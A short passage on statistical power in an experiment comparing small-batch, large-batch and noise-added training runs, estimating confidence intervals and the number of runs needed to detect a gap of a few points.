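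Similar averages would be weaker evidence than a clear gap. With 16 runs per group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 3.6 points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a real shift of 2 or 3 points. The same limit applies to the decisive control, where 16 runs might show that added noise moves large-batch runs towards small-batch behaviour, but not whether it accounts for half or all of a 5-point gap. Showing that the noise-added and small-batch groups differ by less than 2.5 points would take about 69 runs in each.
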